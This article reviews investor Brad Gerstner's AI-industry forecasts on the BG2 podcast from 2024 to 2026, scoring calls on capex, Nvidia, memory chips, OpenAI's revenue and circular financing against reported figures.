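# Brad Gerstner's AI market predictions on BG2 and how they turned out

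## Who Gerstner is, and what he forecast on BG2 in 2024

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor who founded Altimeter Capital in 2008 and hosts BG2, a podcast on technology, markets and investing. Since January 2024 he has used the show to forecast how much companies will spend on artificial intelligence, how much the chipmaker Nvidia will grow, and whether the companies selling AI will earn enough to justify the spending. His guests have included some of the people who make those spending decisions, such as chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Altimeter owns shares in many of the companies he discusses, so he has a financial stake in the boom he describes.

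Gerstner trained as a lawyer, went to business school, and helped start an online travel company that he and his partners sold to the media executive Barry Diller in 2001. He learned the hedge-fund trade under Paul Reeder of PAR Capital and opened Altimeter during the financial crisis with less than $5 million. The firm peaked at over $21 billion in 2021 and held a little over $10 billion in late 2023, as he told the investor Elad Gil in *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner on Macro, Tech and Startups*. About half was in funds that buy public shares and half in venture funds, which back private companies. He wanted each half to inform the other, so that what he heard from startups would help him decide whether to buy or sell Nvidia.

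His financial interests changed over 2024. Altimeter already held Nvidia and was one of the largest shareholders in the data company Snowflake. As of January, it had not invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models). Gerstner said he found their financing hard to understand and feared that free models would drive prices to zero, though he also worried that he was missing "the biggest thing in the world". By September, Altimeter was in talks with OpenAI, as he confirmed in BG2's *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC* (2024). A 2026 profile on the website that hosts the episode's transcript quotes him as saying he had 80% of his capital in makers of memory and computing chips.

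BG2's first episode came out on 25 January 2024, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast BG2Pod*. Gerstner's co-host was Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an early backer of Uber and Zillow. In 2024 Gerstner usually argued that demand for AI was real, while Gurley usually doubted it. Gurley later warned of a bubble, and in October 2025 he announced that he was leaving the podcast.

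### The method and the scoring rule

In BG2's January 2025 episode *Market Predictions, Rates & Inflation, DOGE, CES, AI Compute*, Gerstner described how he forecasts. Each December he reviews the year's mistakes, then tries to picture the world the following December. He and everyone on his team write down their views independently before meeting to compare notes. He also asks them for the "boogeyman", the thing nobody is thinking about that could go wrong.

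The exercise informs the fund's net exposure, which is its bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling ones, as a share of its capital. He measures this in "units of risk". In his example, a manager with $5 billion in public shares and nine units of risk is betting $4.5 billion, or 90%, on the market going up. Three units would be 30%.

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a deadline and a threshold. Each forecast is rated right, partly right, wrong, open, or too vague to score. Where Wall Street analysts had a consensus estimate (their average forecast) at the time, the forecast is compared with it, since agreeing with everyone else shows little skill. Guests' forecasts are attributed to the guests, even when Gerstner repeats them.

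Most of the available transcripts are machine-made, so doubtful wording and attributions need to be checked against the recording. Several transcripts don't name the speakers, and the one for September 2024 puts both hosts' greetings under Gerstner's name. A misheard word can also reverse a forecast. In one April 2024 transcript, the power source America needs to scale up "is not gas", but the surrounding sentences make clear that the speaker said "nat gas".

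### January to April: cautious on prices, bullish on computing

Gerstner came to the first episode from his annual briefing to Altimeter's investors. Large technology shares had more than recovered from the slump of 2022, and a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index traded about 36% above its ten-year average valuation. He therefore expected 2024 to be "more challenging" and was aiming for returns of 20–30%, down from about 80% at the start of 2023, according to A Letter Day's *Letter #151*.

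The year turned out better than that. In January 2025, he said earnings at Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had grown 44% in 2024, compared with 2% for the other companies in the S&P 500. He did not expect to see years like 2023 and 2024 again. He claimed "a great year" for his own fund but gave no figure, so the return target is too vague to score.

He made a firmer call on growth, saying Altimeter expected Microsoft, Amazon and Snowflake all to grow faster in 2024, which he called unheard of at their scale. That was partly right at best, since the companies' annual reports show that only Microsoft did. Its revenue growth rose from 7% to 16% between its 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, while Amazon's slipped from 12% to 11% and Snowflake's fell from 36% to 29%. He also thought the "dam" would break on stock-market listings in the second half of the year, because startups needed cash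 and would accept lower valuations. He recalled that a normal year brought more than 100 technology listings but did not say how many he expected, so this forecast is too vague to judge. His claim that technology will make up more than 15% of world GDP in five to ten years can't be judged until 2029 at the earliest.

The episode of 22 February covered Nvidia, chip factories and the $7 trillion associated with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for meeting AI's computing needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the world would spend $2 trillion rather than $1 trillion on data centers over five years. In *Ep6. AI Demand / Supply*, from early April, Gerstner recalled his chart breaking down that $2 trillion by year, and argued that the orders were now arriving from hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centers and rent out computing),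 ordinary businesses and Gulf governments.

Gerstner based his case for "virtually unlimited" demand, the show's title for that chapter, on falling prices. People don't buy ten phones because phones get cheaper, he argued, but they do use more of some things as the price falls. He said air fares had dropped by 90% since 1971 and travel had risen tenfold. If computing followed the same pattern, analysts who sized its market the way they size the phone market would greatly underestimate it. Gurley was unimpressed. He replied that cheaper houses would also sell in greater numbers, which doesn't show how much people want the product at today's price. He had also seen companies promise that language models would change every part of their business, then "come off of it a little bit" when he asked again.

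Spending did rise, though Gurley had a point about the logic. The combined capital expenditure (capex) of Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Oracle went from about $160 billion in 2023 to roughly $260 billion in 2024, by the hosts' count in January 2025. Capex is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centers, chips and power. "Virtually unlimited" is too vague to score. The $2 trillion forecast is Huang's and runs to 2028, so it can't be scored yet, though it now looks more likely to prove too low than too high. By September 2026 Gerstner was saying that about $1.2 trillion in AI revenue would be needed to absorb the capex then under way.

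In the same April episode, Gerstner was less optimistic about AI models that were not at the very frontier. He expected them all to be commoditized, meaning that rival models would become interchangeable and profits would fall. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run, would turn them into "really fast depreciating assets". He also did not think a $20 monthly subscription for a consumer assistant was "defensible", since only one rival would need to give away something as good. He set no deadline for either claim, so neither can be scored. His one clearly checkable forecast that day was that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates before the November election. It did so on 18 September, though when he spoke the market was already pricing in about three cuts by the end of the year.

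### July and August: Cahn's question and the air pocket

By the summer, investors wanted to know where the revenue was. On 11 July the hosts discussed an essay by David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn had set out the arithmetic in September 2023 in *AI's $200B Question*. If Nvidia sells $50 billion of chips a year, and each dollar of chips needs about another dollar of energy to run it, the data centers cost $100 billion. The businesses using those chips also need a margin, say 50%, so they must bring in $200 billion over the chips' lifetime to pay back one year's investment. After counting the revenue he could see, Cahn found a shortfall of $125 billion for each year of spending.

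Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* raised the total to $600 billion in June 2024, as Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. The old method multiplies chip sales by four, so $600 billion corresponds to chip sales of $150 billion a year. That was plausible, since the consensus estimate Gerstner showed in August had Nvidia selling $136 billion of data-center products that year and $166 billion the next.

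Cahn was asking a question, not predicting a crash, and Gerstner answered largely with history. In BG2's *Ep14. Public Market Volatility, AI Air Pocket, $GOOG Ruling*, he said that spending had run ahead of revenue in the early years of the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, and that people had still underestimated all three when they looked three to five years ahead. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects spending and revenue to move together, but it doesn't help an investor judge how long the gap can last, and the internet example includes the crash of 2000. If his answer is read as a forecast that AI will have outgrown expectations in three to five years, it can't be judged until at least August 2027.

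He was more cautious with his fund's money. At the start of 2023, he saw an 80% chance that his favored shares would rise 50% and a 20% chance that they would fall 10%, an expected gain of 38%, and he took nine units of risk. By early July 2024, he saw an 80% chance of a 10–20% fall and only a small possible gain, so he cut his risk to three units. His reasons included high prices, the election, signs of a recession and an "AI air pocket".

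The air pocket was a feared pause in demand, in which the big buyers of chips would stop buying until revenue caught up. Gurley had argued for the idea more forcefully than Gerstner had. He said that data centers are slow to build, and that in industries with slow construction, such as hard drives and memory chips in the 1990s, supply and demand were nearly always mismatched. He added that people kept citing data-center growth as proof of demand when it measured supply.

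Gerstner's forecast was partly right. By the episode of 9 August, the S&P 500 had lost 8% and the Nasdaq-100 fund 11%, and Nvidia had dropped from about $140 to around $100 before recovering slightly. Gerstner deserves credit for the direction, because he had talked about reducing risk at the start of the summer. But he gave listeners the 80% odds and the size of the fall only after much of it had happened, and only the Nasdaq's drop reached his range.

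The pause never came. Gerstner had largely dropped the worry by 9 August, after Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon told investors they would keep building. He expected the four to spend about $220 billion on capex that year and not to cut back in 2025, and he was right that spending would continue through 2024. Fortune (2024) reported on 28 August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $30 billion. In November, Huang said sales of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips would beat the company's own estimates, despite production trouble that had delayed them by at least a quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

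### Huang's billion

Huang made the boldest forecast on BG2 that year, in an episode with Gerstner and Clark Tang, a partner at Altimeter, published on 13 October. Gerstner said that inference (running a trained model to answer requests) already brought in more than 40% of Nvidia's revenue and was about to grow because of "chain of reasoning". Huang said it was about to go up "by a billion times". Gerstner offered "a million X", and Huang corrected him to a billion. The quotes come from The Singju Post's transcript, which names the speakers.

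There was a real mechanism behind the number. In September OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Huang said that ChatGPT had answered in one pass and that future systems would make hundreds. OpenAI's charts suggested that each equal step up in quality took about ten times as much computing. But even with a hundredfold increase per question, the remaining factor of ten million would have to come from more users, more questions and programs that call models all day without a person asking. The prediction is too vague to score, because Huang set no deadline and didn't say whether he was counting tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) or computation. Three months later BG2's hosts were paraphrasing him as having said "100,000 times, a million times, maybe even a billion times".

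Gerstner nonetheless told the All-In Summit, a conference run by another investors' podcast, in September 2026 that the forecast was coming true. His evidence was a projected 47 quadrillion inference tokens for the year, as reported in Chinese by 许, in *AI交易”还能继续吗？* (roughly, "Can the 'AI trade' continue?"). A total for one year shows no growth until there is an earlier year to compare it with, and the report of the talk gives none. The natural base is 2024, when Huang spoke. If tokens had grown a billionfold since then, the whole world would have used this many in 2024:

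47,000,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 47 million

ChatGPT alone had about 200 million weekly users by that September, so this would be less than a quarter of a token per user for the year. A deliberately low estimate of 2024 use gives a more useful upper limit on growth. Suppose those users each used just 100 tokens a week, about 75 words, for half of 2024, and nobody else used AI at all. That comes to 520 billion tokens, which means use grew about 90,000-fold by 2026. Real use in 2024 was surely higher, so real growth was lower. For computation to have grown a billionfold instead, each token in 2026 would have to take at least 11,000 times as much computing as one in 2024.

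So the figure does not show anything near a billionfold rise. Gerstner's other evidence points to rapid but much smaller growth. The typical business customer was spending about 17 times as much on AI as 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 40 times as many users as eight months earlier. "Coming true" could still mean "on the way". A billionfold rise over ten years needs growth of about eight times every year, which his numbers don't rule out, although Huang never said it would take ten years.

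## The January 2025 outlook, call by call

Gerstner's clearest set of annual forecasts comes from the BG2 episode of 11 January 2025. He thought the year could be "really phenomenal" for the economy, but he was wary of share prices. Altimeter had started 2023 with net exposure of 95% and 2024 with about 80%. Shares had since become more expensive, with the S&P 500 trading at 23 times earnings, up from 16 at its 2022 low. A big New York fund had told him AI would end like the telecom bust of 2000, and he had heard similar doubts in Omaha from what he called the city's biggest investor.

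Some of his reasoning came from the 23 December 2024 episode with Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel thought the big buyers had firm plans to spend much more in 2025, and that the "reckoning" would come in 2026, when they would stop unless models kept improving. Gerstner adopted Patel's forecast for 2025.

### Capex and the shortage of computing

Gerstner agreed with Patel that capex would be "higher than people think". The six companies in his chart had spent about $260 billion in 2024, and he said analysts expected roughly $60 billion more in 2025, which would bring the total to about $320 billion.

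The actual figure was far higher. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* counts $416 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone, up 66% from $251 billion. Amazon spent $134.7 billion, Microsoft $118 billion, Google $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion.

Other counts are lower. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for the same four companies, and *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gives $383 billion for those four plus Apple. Much of the difference comes from finance leases, which let a company acquire servers now and pay over several years. Platformonomics includes them, and Epoch AI notes that the companies follow different rules. Gerstner was still right, because even the lowest count for four companies is above what he said analysts expected for six.

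Gerstner also correctly saw that analysts were underestimating capex growth again, though he gave no figure of his own. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), analysts began both 2024 and 2025 expecting capex to grow about 20%, and both times it grew more than 50%.

Gurley asked whether the companies were caught in a prisoner's dilemma, each spending because its rivals were. He suggested that if Microsoft announced $60 billion for the next year instead of $80 billion, investors would conclude that it was losing. Gerstner granted that some of the spending might be defensive. But he thought it "fairly conspiratorial" to say the companies were spending for appearances, since Microsoft had been short of computing power all year and OpenAI had held back products for the same reason. The high capex that followed doesn't settle the argument,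 because both men's explanations predict it.

In December, Gerstner had made a related claim that fared worse. He said the big buyers would not spend "way ahead" of revenue, because Microsoft's Nadella planned his purchases around the revenue he expected that year and over the next couple of years. If infrastructure spending grew 30% a year, inference revenue would have to grow at about that rate too. Patel objected that the buyers were already spending ahead of revenue, and Gerstner conceded that they were. At Amazon's cloud business, capex rose 81% in 2025, by Platformonomics' count, while revenue rose about 20%. Gerstner didn't define "way ahead", so the claim is too vague to score, but the gap between Amazon's capex and revenue growth counts against it. Patel's reckoning hadn't arrived by February 2026 either, when the four companies planned to spend around $650 billion that year, according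 to Axios.

Gerstner also said that the industry would end 2025 still short of computing power, because more than 300 million people a week were using ChatGPT and the new reasoning models were "compute hogs". Patel had just described rents for Nvidia's older H100 chips as "tanking", which was some evidence against this prediction. But the large companies did stay short. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it expected shortages to last until at least the following June. Early in 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "We're monetizing capacity as fast as we can install it", as Channel Dive reported. Both companies had an interest in justifying their spending, but they were also admitting they couldn't serve all their customers.

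### Nvidia's share, and a mislabeled chart

Gerstner called Nvidia the most obvious beneficiary. He said Altimeter had owned the shares since they cost $120 and that the comparable price was now $1,450 to $1,500, so the firm's oldest shares had risen about twelvefold. When his analysts suggested buying power companies instead, he asked why that was better than buying more Nvidia.

Gerstner showed a chart of what he called consensus data-center revenue for Nvidia, but the figures were almost certainly the company's total revenue. The chart showed $61 billion in 2023, close to $200 billion in 2025, and a rise of about $60 billion between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so the chart's 2023 is the company's fiscal 2024. NVIDIA (2024) reported total revenue of $60.9 billion for that year, including about $47.5 billion from data centers. NVIDIA (2025) reported total revenue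 of $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025, which also fits the chart.

For fiscal 2026, which is roughly calendar 2025, NVIDIA (2026) reported $193.7 billion in data-center revenue and $215.9 billion in total revenue. Both beat the consensus. Total revenue was about 8% above $200 billion, and data-center revenue was about 5% above the $183.8 billion that analysts expected in February 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Individual estimates had ranged from $152.4 billion to $236 billion. Nvidia fell slightly short only if the $200 billion is treated as data-center revenue, as he labeled it.

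Gerstner thought the consensus implied that Nvidia would lose market share in 2025, and he didn't believe it would. His argument was weak. He compared the $60 billion rise in Nvidia's revenue with the $60 billion rise in the big companies' capex, but capex also covers land, buildings and power. If Nvidia's extra sales equaled all of the extra capex, its share would seem to be rising. His argument works only if Nvidia's many other customers were also buying more, as he said they were, or if capex was going to beat expectations, which it did.

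His conclusion held up better than his argument. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 68%, while capex at Platformonomics' four companies grew 66%, so Nvidia's revenue went from about 46% of their capex to 47%. This is a rough measure, since Nvidia sells to many other customers, but it shows no sign that Nvidia lost share. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own AI chips, wasn't gaining on Nvidia either, as its AI revenue grew 65% in its 2025 fiscal year.

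Gerstner came closest to making a numerical forecast of his own when he discussed Nvidia's valuation. He said the shares traded at 36 times consensus earnings but "closer to 28 or 30 times our estimates". At a share price of $145 to $150 (his figures, adjusted for a stock split), those multiples implied that his firm, Altimeter, expected Nvidia to earn roughly $4.80 to $5.40 a share. Nvidia earned $4.90 in fiscal 2026, or $4.77 by its adjusted measure. If he meant that year, Altimeter's estimate was good, though a little high.

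Gerstner had mentioned that a small, capable model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek was making people ask whether AI needed so many chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model, but ended 2025 up 39%. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026, nearly half the total for all of fiscal 2026.

### Memory, at six times earnings

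Altimeter also owned memory-chip shares, and Gerstner said there was a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside Nvidia's processors. SK Hynix of South Korea was the main supplier. Gurley pointed out that it traded at about six times its expected earnings, which he called "insanely low for most companies".

Patel had explained in December why reasoning models need so much memory. Before giving a 1,000-token answer, a reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens of working, so it produces about ten times as much text as a model that answers directly. It has to keep all that text in memory, so a server can handle only a quarter or a fifth as many users at once, and each token costs four or five times as much. Together, the two effects raise the cost of an answer about fiftyfold.

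The argument was over what would happen after the shortage. Memory makers have usually built too many factories in good times, and prices have then collapsed. A low multiple of earnings can therefore signal that profits are near their peak. Gurley recalled that the rule for hard-drive stocks was to buy at the highest multiple and sell at the lowest. Gerstner thought memory had become a more sophisticated product and that the rise in demand was "secular, not cyclical", meaning it would last. Patel was less sure. He said buyers could still switch between suppliers whose chips reached the same technical level, and that profit margins on high-bandwidth memory were good but not fantastic.

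As an investment, this was one of Gerstner's best calls. SK Hynix's operating profit about doubled in 2025, and its share price more than tripled. Memory prices then rose so much that RBC Capital Markets attributed about $98 billion of the AI infrastructure spending planned for 2026 to the increase. But both sides expected a boom, so whether memory has stopped being cyclical will become clear only when the new factories open.

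### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

For OpenAI, Gerstner started from a rumored revenue run-rate of $4–5 billion at the end of 2024. He said a company at that stage should at least double, so "you start thinking about 10 billion plus". OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, and its run-rate passed $20 billion by the end of the year. He was right, but the forecast took little skill, because OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion had been in the press since September 2024. Altimeter had invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and Gerstner took care to say he was using only public figures.

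He was more doubtful about OpenAI's rivals. He said that many smaller labs, including France's Mistral, had raised the "white flag" because they lacked the revenue to keep up. This was premature for Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and kept training models. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly below $1 billion, and he asked whether it could "afford to keep up" but didn't answer. He therefore made no prediction to score, but Anthropic ended 2025 with run-rate revenue of about $9 billion.

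His clearest mistake concerned Google. He said it faced the largest "innovator's dilemma" in Silicon Valley's history because its old business was so profitable that any replacement would make it poorer. He argued that Google kept nearly all of each extra dollar of search revenue, but would have to share the market for AI assistants with OpenAI, Meta and others. He called it "almost impossible" to replace such a business. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if the whole market grew so much that a smaller share would be enough, and said investors had "plenty of time to wait and see".

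Waiting was expensive, because shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, rose about 65% in 2025. Verdict reports that its revenue grew 15% to $402.8 billion and its net income grew 32% to $132.2 billion. Net income overstates how well the main business did, because it was higher than operating income, so some of it came from elsewhere. Operating income grew 15% to $129 billion. That was 32% of revenue, the same as in 2024, so AI had not yet reduced the company's operating margin. Google's own assistant was growing too, with 750 million people using the Gemini app each month, according to PPC Land (2026).

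Gerstner could still prove right about search, since he set no deadline, but Gurley had the better view for 2025. In the same conversation, Gurley suggested that Gmail, Google's office software and Android might make Google "the perfect AI basket of assets".

### Open models, coding agents and hotel bookings

Gerstner expected "a lot more companies" to release open-weight models in 2025. He didn't say how many, but that year's releases went in the direction he predicted. DeepSeek released its reasoning model nine days after the episode, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Nvidia followed with its Nemotron 3 family in December.

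He also predicted "dramatic breakthroughs" in coding. Startups had been getting general models to write software, and he thought Google and OpenAI would now build much better agents on top of their reasoning models. Both did so. OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, and Google opened its coding agent Jules to the public the same month. But Anthropic, which he hadn't named, made the product that did most to establish the market. It released a preview of Claude Code in February, and by November Claude Code had run-rate revenue of $1 billion, more than Anthropic's entire reported revenue when Gerstner asked whether the company could keep up.

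Gerstner also expected OpenAI's ordinary chat models and reasoning models to blend, "because ultimately it's one model". At the time, OpenAI sold them separately, and users had to choose between them. In August it released GPT-5, which automatically adjusts how long it reasons about a question. GPT-5 was technically a system that switched between models, but users no longer had to choose.

He also thought ChatGPT would gain "memory and actions". Memory was an easy prediction, since ChatGPT could already store some facts about its users. In April 2025 it began drawing on all of a user's past conversations. His example of an action was booking a hotel, which one of his partners had tried with an Anthropic model that could operate a computer. Gerstner called the results "fairly embryonic" but expected OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, to make such agents "very, very capable".

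Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released an agent that could fill in forms and make bookings, at first only for Americans paying $200 a month. Subscribers paying $20 got a successor in July. Getting people to buy things this way proved harder. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people pay for goods inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, it went back to leaving payment to the merchants' own systems and concentrated on helping people find products. In late 2026, it introduced Dots, personal agents that can make purchases through any account the user connects. Gerstner was right that the feature would exist in 2025, but too optimistic about how well it would work.

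### Politics, markets and other people's forecasts

On regulation, Gerstner suspected that Donald Trump would rescind all or most of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on his first day in office, as he had promised during the campaign. Gerstner also said he would be "shocked" if Texas passed a proposed law that would have made companies publish risk assessments for their AI products. Texas dropped most of those duties but passed a narrower AI law in June 2025. Gerstner expected federal rules to replace the states' laws but didn't say when. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to reject an attempt to block state AI laws.

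For the stock market, he thought a gain of 10–15% was possible if earnings outside technology grew much faster than 2024's 2% and interest rates stayed below 5%. Both conditions held. The yield on ten-year government bonds peaked near 4.8% in January, and the S&P 500 rose 16.4%, slightly more than he had suggested. He expected rates to fall because the new administration would cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the budget, enough to offset its tax cuts. Rates did fall, but federal spending rose from about $6.7 trillion to $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, and the July tax law was set to add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Tariffs caused the year's worst shock, a drop of almost 19% in the S&P 500 between February and early April.

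The episode's boldest forecasts were Elon Musk's. BG2 quoted him as saying AI could do any cognitive task within "max three or four years", and Gerstner added that Musk expected millions of humanoid robots by 2028. Gerstner used the first forecast to argue that AI could replace trillions of dollars' worth of human labor, but he qualified the argument with "if you believe that to be true". Neither forecast is due before 2028, and neither counts toward Gerstner's record.

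| Gerstner's call for 2025 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capex will beat expectations | At least $359 billion for four companies, against about $320 billion expected for six | Right |
| Buyers won't spend far ahead of revenue | Amazon's cloud capex rose 81%, its revenue about 20% | Too vague to score |
| Computing will still be short in December | Amazon and Microsoft were still short | Right |
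| Nvidia won't lose share | Data-center revenue rose 68%, capex at four big buyers 66% | Right |
| Memory is short and SK Hynix misjudged | Shares more than tripled | Right |
| Demand for memory is no longer cyclical | No downturn yet to test it | Open |
| OpenAI will reach "10 billion plus" | About $13 billion in revenue | Right |
| Google can't easily replace its search profits | Operating income rose 15%, shares about 65% | Wrong for 2025, open after that |
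| More companies will release open-weight models | OpenAI, DeepSeek and Nvidia all did | Right |
| Google and OpenAI will ship much better coding agents | Both did, but Anthropic set the pace | Right |
| Chat and reasoning models will blend | GPT-5 combined them for users | Right |
| ChatGPT will gain better memory | It began using all past chats in April | Right |
| ChatGPT will book hotels capably | Subscribers got the feature, but it worked less well than he expected | Partly right |
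| Trump will rescind Biden's AI order | He did so on 20 January | Right |
| Texas won't pass its AI bill | A much narrower law passed | Partly right |
| Shares can gain 10–15% on two conditions | Both held, and the S&P 500 rose 16.4% | Right |
| Budget cuts will offset the tax cuts | Spending and projected deficits rose | Wrong |

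## Would AI revenue arrive? September 2025 to spring 2026

By the fall of 2025, the argument had moved from whether companies would keep building data centers to whether customers would pay enough to justify them. In an episode that BG2 (2025) released on 26 September, Gerstner asked Jensen Huang for the percentage chance of a computing glut in the next three to five years. Huang gave no percentage but said the chances were "extremely low" until the world had replaced its general-purpose processors with chips like Nvidia's, which would take a few years.

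Gerstner later repeated that answer in stronger terms. In BG2's 14 October episode, *AI Bubble, Stablecoin Boom, and Runnin' Down a Dream* (2025), he told listeners that Huang saw "zero chance" of a glut for two to three years, although the clip he then played had the original wording. In its 31 October episode, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special* (2025), he asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to agree that a glut was almost impossible in the next two to three years.

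Altman said a glut of computing capacity would come "for sure", but he couldn't tell whether in two years or six. He said the price of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year, and he had some fear that people would end up running on a laptop the AI that the industry was building giant data centers to provide. Nadella said nobody could really predict the cycles of supply and demand. His immediate problem was a shortage of buildings with power, which left him with chips he couldn't plug in.

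### The $100 billion estimate

Gerstner gave the estimate of $100 billion in AI revenue for 2026 in the September episode. He called it "our estimate", meaning Altimeter's. It left out Meta and the chips that run recommender engines, the systems that choose which videos, posts or products people see. He said skeptics would want it to reach at least $1 trillion by 2030, and asked Huang whether he could see a way there.

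Huang said yes, and added that "we're already there". He counted all of the big internet companies' revenue as AI revenue because they had moved their recommendations and advertising onto AI chips. Gerstner steered him back to new revenue, which is the more useful measure because Meta's advertising sales existed before the AI boom and can't show whether the extra spending is paying off.

Huang based his case for growth on wages. He put the value of human thinking at about $50 trillion a year and supposed that AI would add $10 trillion to it. If the companies selling that AI spent half of the money on infrastructure, they would spend $5 trillion a year. Altimeter's Clark Tang put the market at the time at about $400 billion. Huang's $5 trillion figure depends on the $10 trillion assumption, which he introduced with the words "let's pick a number".

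Gerstner was more accurate about Nvidia itself. He pointed out that the consensus estimate had its growth slowing to 8% from 2027 to 2030, which made no sense if its customers meant what they said about their plans. In October he showed the same analysts' forecast in dollars, with revenue rising from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $350 billion at the end of the decade. By the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's data-center business alone had annualized revenue of $356 billion, so the company reached that level at least three years early. Gerstner gave no figure of his own, but he was right that the analysts' forecast was far too low.

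### Suppliers that fund their customers

The October episode was Gurley's last as a regular host. Gerstner showed a chart of $3 trillion in data center construction over five years, or about 60 gigawatts, since the industry measures data centers by the power they draw. Gurley worried about the amount and even more about how companies were financing it.

Gurley complained about circular revenue, in which a supplier funds the customer that buys its products. He traced the practice to Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI, part of which was credits for Microsoft's cloud. When OpenAI spent the credits, Microsoft recorded revenue without receiving cash. Gurley thought Amazon and Google had since done the same with other startups, and that boards now felt they had to join in or fall behind.

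Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup, and the startup spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales. It has its money back and owns shares in the startup, but it has handed over the chips. If the startup could have raised the money elsewhere and bought the same chips, the sales reflect real demand. If it would otherwise have bought only $6 billion worth, the other $4 billion in sales came from the investment and may disappear when the investing stops.

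Gerstner accepted that test. He said he would see "big red flags" if a chip had only one customer and that customer could pay only with the chipmaker's money. Gerstner, who said he was an Nvidia shareholder, didn't think Nvidia was in that position. Nvidia had announced in September that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI over time, while OpenAI built data centers that could bring Nvidia $400 billion in sales. On those figures, Nvidia would fund at most a quarter of the purchases, and OpenAI would have to get the other $300 billion from its own revenue, other investors and lenders. Gerstner added that OpenAI was free to buy other chips, and that its funding rounds had attracted more money than it needed.

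Roytburg (2025), in *Jensen Huang doesn’t care about Sam Altman’s AI hype fears*, reported that Nvidia's deals reminded Deutsche Bank's analysts of past bubbles, when companies in effect paid customers to buy their products. The analysts conceded that the deals might be a small share of revenue, but thought Nvidia was so large that any setback could disrupt the whole market.

Gurley's best point was that CoreWeave's sales, normally one of the first places to look for a slowdown, might now hold up even if demand fell. Nvidia had promised to buy any computing that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, couldn't sell to anyone else. Gerstner replied that both companies were public and that analysts would ask about the arrangement every quarter. Gurley concluded that circular deals made overbuilding more likely and that people would be slower to notice it. Since he expected a delay, the lack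 of a crash in the following year doesn't count against him.

Gerstner offered two weak reassurances that the buyers could afford their spending. One was a chart showing that the five largest buyers would spend 66% of their operating cash flow on capex in 2025. The consensus estimate was that this share would peak that year and then fall to 45–50%, but spending kept climbing. By June 2026 he was saying that free cash flow (the cash left after capex) at the biggest technology companies had dropped about 80% from a few years before, according to The Transcript Desk, in *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*.

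The other was a calculation about OpenAI. He added up its deals and found that it would owe about $150 billion in capex in 2030. He said it would need at least $150 billion in revenue to justify that, and called such revenue "more than plausible". But a company that spent all its revenue on capex would have nothing left for staff or electricity. The 66% he cited for the big buyers was a share of operating cash flow, which is what remains after those costs. At 66%, OpenAI would need about $227 billion in operating cash flow, and far more in revenue. OpenAI could still reach $150 billion in revenue in 2030, but that wouldn't show it could afford its plans.

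### OpenAI and the $13 billion question

At the end of October, Gerstner asked Altman how OpenAI could pay for the computing it had committed to buy. OpenAI reportedly had $13 billion in revenue for 2025, and it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over the next four or five years. Over five years, that is $280 billion a year, more than 21 times its 2025 revenue.

Altman bristled, Fortune (2025) reported. He said OpenAI was doing "well more revenue than that", and told Gerstner, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." He said OpenAI was betting that revenue would keep growing steeply, from ChatGPT, from selling computing and models to other companies, from a consumer device, and from AI that could automate science. He admitted that "we might screw it up", and said that too little computing would also mean too little revenue. Nadella backed him up and said OpenAI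 had beaten every business plan he had seen from it.

Later, Gerstner imagined OpenAI going public once its revenue passed $100 billion in 2028 or 2029. Altman cut in with "How about 27?" Gerstner had asked the hard question that many shareholders would have avoided, but he was still a shareholder. After Altman left, Gerstner said Altimeter was "certainly a buyer, not a seller". On 2 November he posted that OpenAI's revenue would far exceed $13 billion in 2025 and reach $100 billion sooner than people expected.

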